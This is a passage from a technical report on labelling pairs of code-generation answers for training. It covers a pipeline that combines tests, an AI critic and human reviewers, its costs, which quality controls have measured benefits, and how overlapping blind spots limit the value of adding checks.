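| What it misses | Faults that need specialist knowledge or an unusual input | Readability, and any requirement without a test | Behaviour that only appears when the code runs, unless someone supplies the results |

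### A combined pipeline

A developer can use the cheap checks on every pair and save people for the cases that those checks leave open. Before any labelling starts, the developer audits the tests by running them on a correct program and on several wrong ones. The pipeline then has five steps:

1. **Run both answers** in identical sandboxes. The harness repeats any run that failed because of the infrastructure.
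2. **Run every available test.** A larger suite doesn't always include the smaller one. Zhang found that the original MBPP tests and the extra tests in MBPP+ had no inputs in common for 313 of 378 exercises.
3. **Ask a critic** to find faults in both answers, without telling it which one passed. If it claims that an input breaks a program, the harness tries that input.
4. **Send disagreements and ties to people**, along with pairs that have no usable tests. Each annotator records a verdict before reading the critique, so that the critic's mistakes don't shape the first judgement.
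5. **Have experts review a random sample without a time limit.** The sample should include pairs that no person has seen.

McAleese and colleagues offer a way to order the queue in step 4. They scored critiques with CriticGPT's reward model and sent people the answers with the highest-scoring critiques first. This raised the chance of finding a real problem and reduced the number of invented ones.

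This example of the pipeline uses assumed figures, not results from a study. Of 10,000 pairs, 6,000 have usable tests after the audit. Each answer in those pairs has a 70% chance of passing, independently of the other, and the critic disputes 10% of the test results that favour one answer. For the other 4,000 pairs, the developer accepts an automatic label only if the critic finds a reasonable input that crashes one program and not the other, which happens in 10% of cases.

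| Result | Pairs | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| One answer passes, and the critic raises no objection | 2,268 | Label from the tests |
| One answer passes, but the critic disputes the result | 252 | People |
| Both pass | 2,940 | People |
| Both fail | 540 | No label |
| No usable tests, but one program crashes | 400 | Label from the crash |
| No usable tests and no such crash | 3,600 | People |

People still have to judge 6,792 pairs, about two-thirds of the total. The cost table also assumes that the 6,000 tested pairs come from 600 tasks whose tests take an hour each to audit, that the critic uses as many tokens per pair as Anthropic's coding session, and that experts spend 100 minutes on each of 200 sampled pairs.

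| Item | Three people on every pair in the queue | One person on pairs where both pass |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing the tests | $38,700 | $38,700 |
| Running the code | $200 | $200 |
| Critic | $5,800 | $5,800 |
| Human labels | $170,700 | $121,400 |
| Expert review of the sample | $21,500 | $21,500 |
| Total | About $237,000 | About $188,000 |

Having three people label everything would cost $251,000, so the full pipeline saves only about 6%. The saving grows to 25% if one person instead of three chooses between answers that both passed. Using one person is reasonable because those choices are mostly about style, which has no right answer for a majority vote to find. The developer loses some protection against bugs the tests missed, although the critic has already checked for them.

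The audit is a one-off cost. If another 10,000 pairs come from the same 600 tasks, the totals fall to about $198,000 and $149,000.

A better model can make the pipeline more expensive. If 90% of answers pass the tests, only one answer passes in 1,080 of the 6,000 tested pairs, and both pass in 4,860. With three reviewers on every pair in the queue, the total rises to about $281,000, which is more than the cost of sending every pair to people.

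The main reason to combine the checks is therefore to find more faults. Whether the resulting labels train a better model is unknown.

### Which quality controls have measured benefits?

*Planted bugs* are answers with a known fault, mixed in with ordinary work. They show how often an annotator misses a fault, which can't be learned from agreement between annotators. The estimate is rough unless there are many planted bugs. An annotator who catches 14 of 20 could have a true catch rate from about 48% to 85%.

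McAleese and colleagues found that contractors comparing critiques of code agreed more often when they had a description of a known bug to refer to. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automatic evaluations, and the researchers suspect that disagreement among the contractors was the reason. These results show that a known bug makes critiques easier to grade, but not that hidden planted bugs make annotators more careful.

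The person who planted a bug shouldn't be the only one to grade the work on it, because OpenAI's contractors usually rated their own bug descriptions higher than independent reviewers did.

*Repeat labelling* has weaker support than its popularity suggests. Liu and colleagues reported the accuracy of the majority vote of three developers but not of single developers, so their results don't show how much accuracy the second and third opinions added for about $17 a pair. OpenAI had more experienced reviewers recheck a random sample of each contractor's tasks (a median of 14%), but did not report how many errors they found.

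A second reviewer probably finds more problems when given new information, such as the critiques in OpenAI's recheck of "flawless" answers, than when repeating the first reviewer's work.

*Execution logs* solve the problem that Krishnamurthi described at Snorkel AI, where nobody could tell which reviewers had run the code. A central service records the output, errors and other details of each run. Krishnamurthi reports that this removed the guesswork but gives no error rates from before and after the change. The log is more useful if it also keeps the inputs, because a reviewer can satisfy a rule to run the code by running `n_lists(3)` once. Without the input, nobody can tell how little that run tested.

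*An "unable to verify" option* also lacks a measured benefit, but there is a good case for it. The developers in CodePrefBench marked most security pairs as equally secure. Some may have checked both programs and found no difference, while others may not have known what to look for. A separate option would help identify the pairs that need a specialist.

Annotators may not use an "unable to verify" option much. OpenAI's contractors could decline tasks but declined only 4%, usually because the task was broken or not in English. DataAnnotation pays by the task, so an annotator who spends an extra half hour on a doubtful program earns less per hour. If marking a program "unable to verify" pays nothing, annotators have a financial reason to guess instead.

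*Auditing the tests* is the best-supported way to find bad labels, because Zhang's audit predicted fairly well which exercises would reward wrong code. Its benefit to the finished model is still unproven.

### Checks that miss the same faults

Suppose each check misses 30% of wrong programs. If the misses are independent, three checks together miss 0.3³, or 2.7%. But some faults may be invisible to all of them. Let s be the share of wrong programs with such a fault, and let m be the chance that a check misses any other fault. After k checks, the share of wrong programs that nobody has caught is

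s + (1 − s) × m^k

The table keeps each single check at a 30% miss rate and changes only the size of the shared blind spot.

| Number of checks | No shared blind spot | s = 10% | s = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10% | 20% |

If three checks all miss the same 10% of errors, together they miss more than two independent checks would, and adding more checks of the same kind helps very little. Zhang cites a similar limit on generating answers until one passes the tests. If the tests accept some wrong programs, more computing can't raise accuracy above a certain level.

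The many ties on security in CodePrefBench are probably due to gaps in knowledge that the general programmers share. A fourth general programmer would cost another $8.40 a pair and would probably have the same gaps. A security specialist or an automatic scanner would be a better use of the money.

Zhang's small test of two models on each other's mistakes suggests that using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. Zhang also cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, it can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed to measure that model's performance, however the developer corrects for the judge's bias. Although the proof isn't about labelling pairs, it is a reason not to expect cheap judges to replace most expert review.

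The way a developer combines checks can also make them less independent. An annotator who first sees "all tests passed" may stop looking for bugs. A critic that writes the tests and then reviews the code can misread the request the same way both times. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones, which could make the trained model worse.

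A developer can measure how much the checks' misses overlap by running every check on the same planted bugs. Suppose reviewers miss 60 of 200 bugs and the tests miss 40. If the misses were independent, about 12 bugs would get past both. If 30 do, the developer should look at what those 30 have in common before adding another check. If most of them appear only on large inputs, one slow test that uses large inputs will catch more of them than another reviewer.
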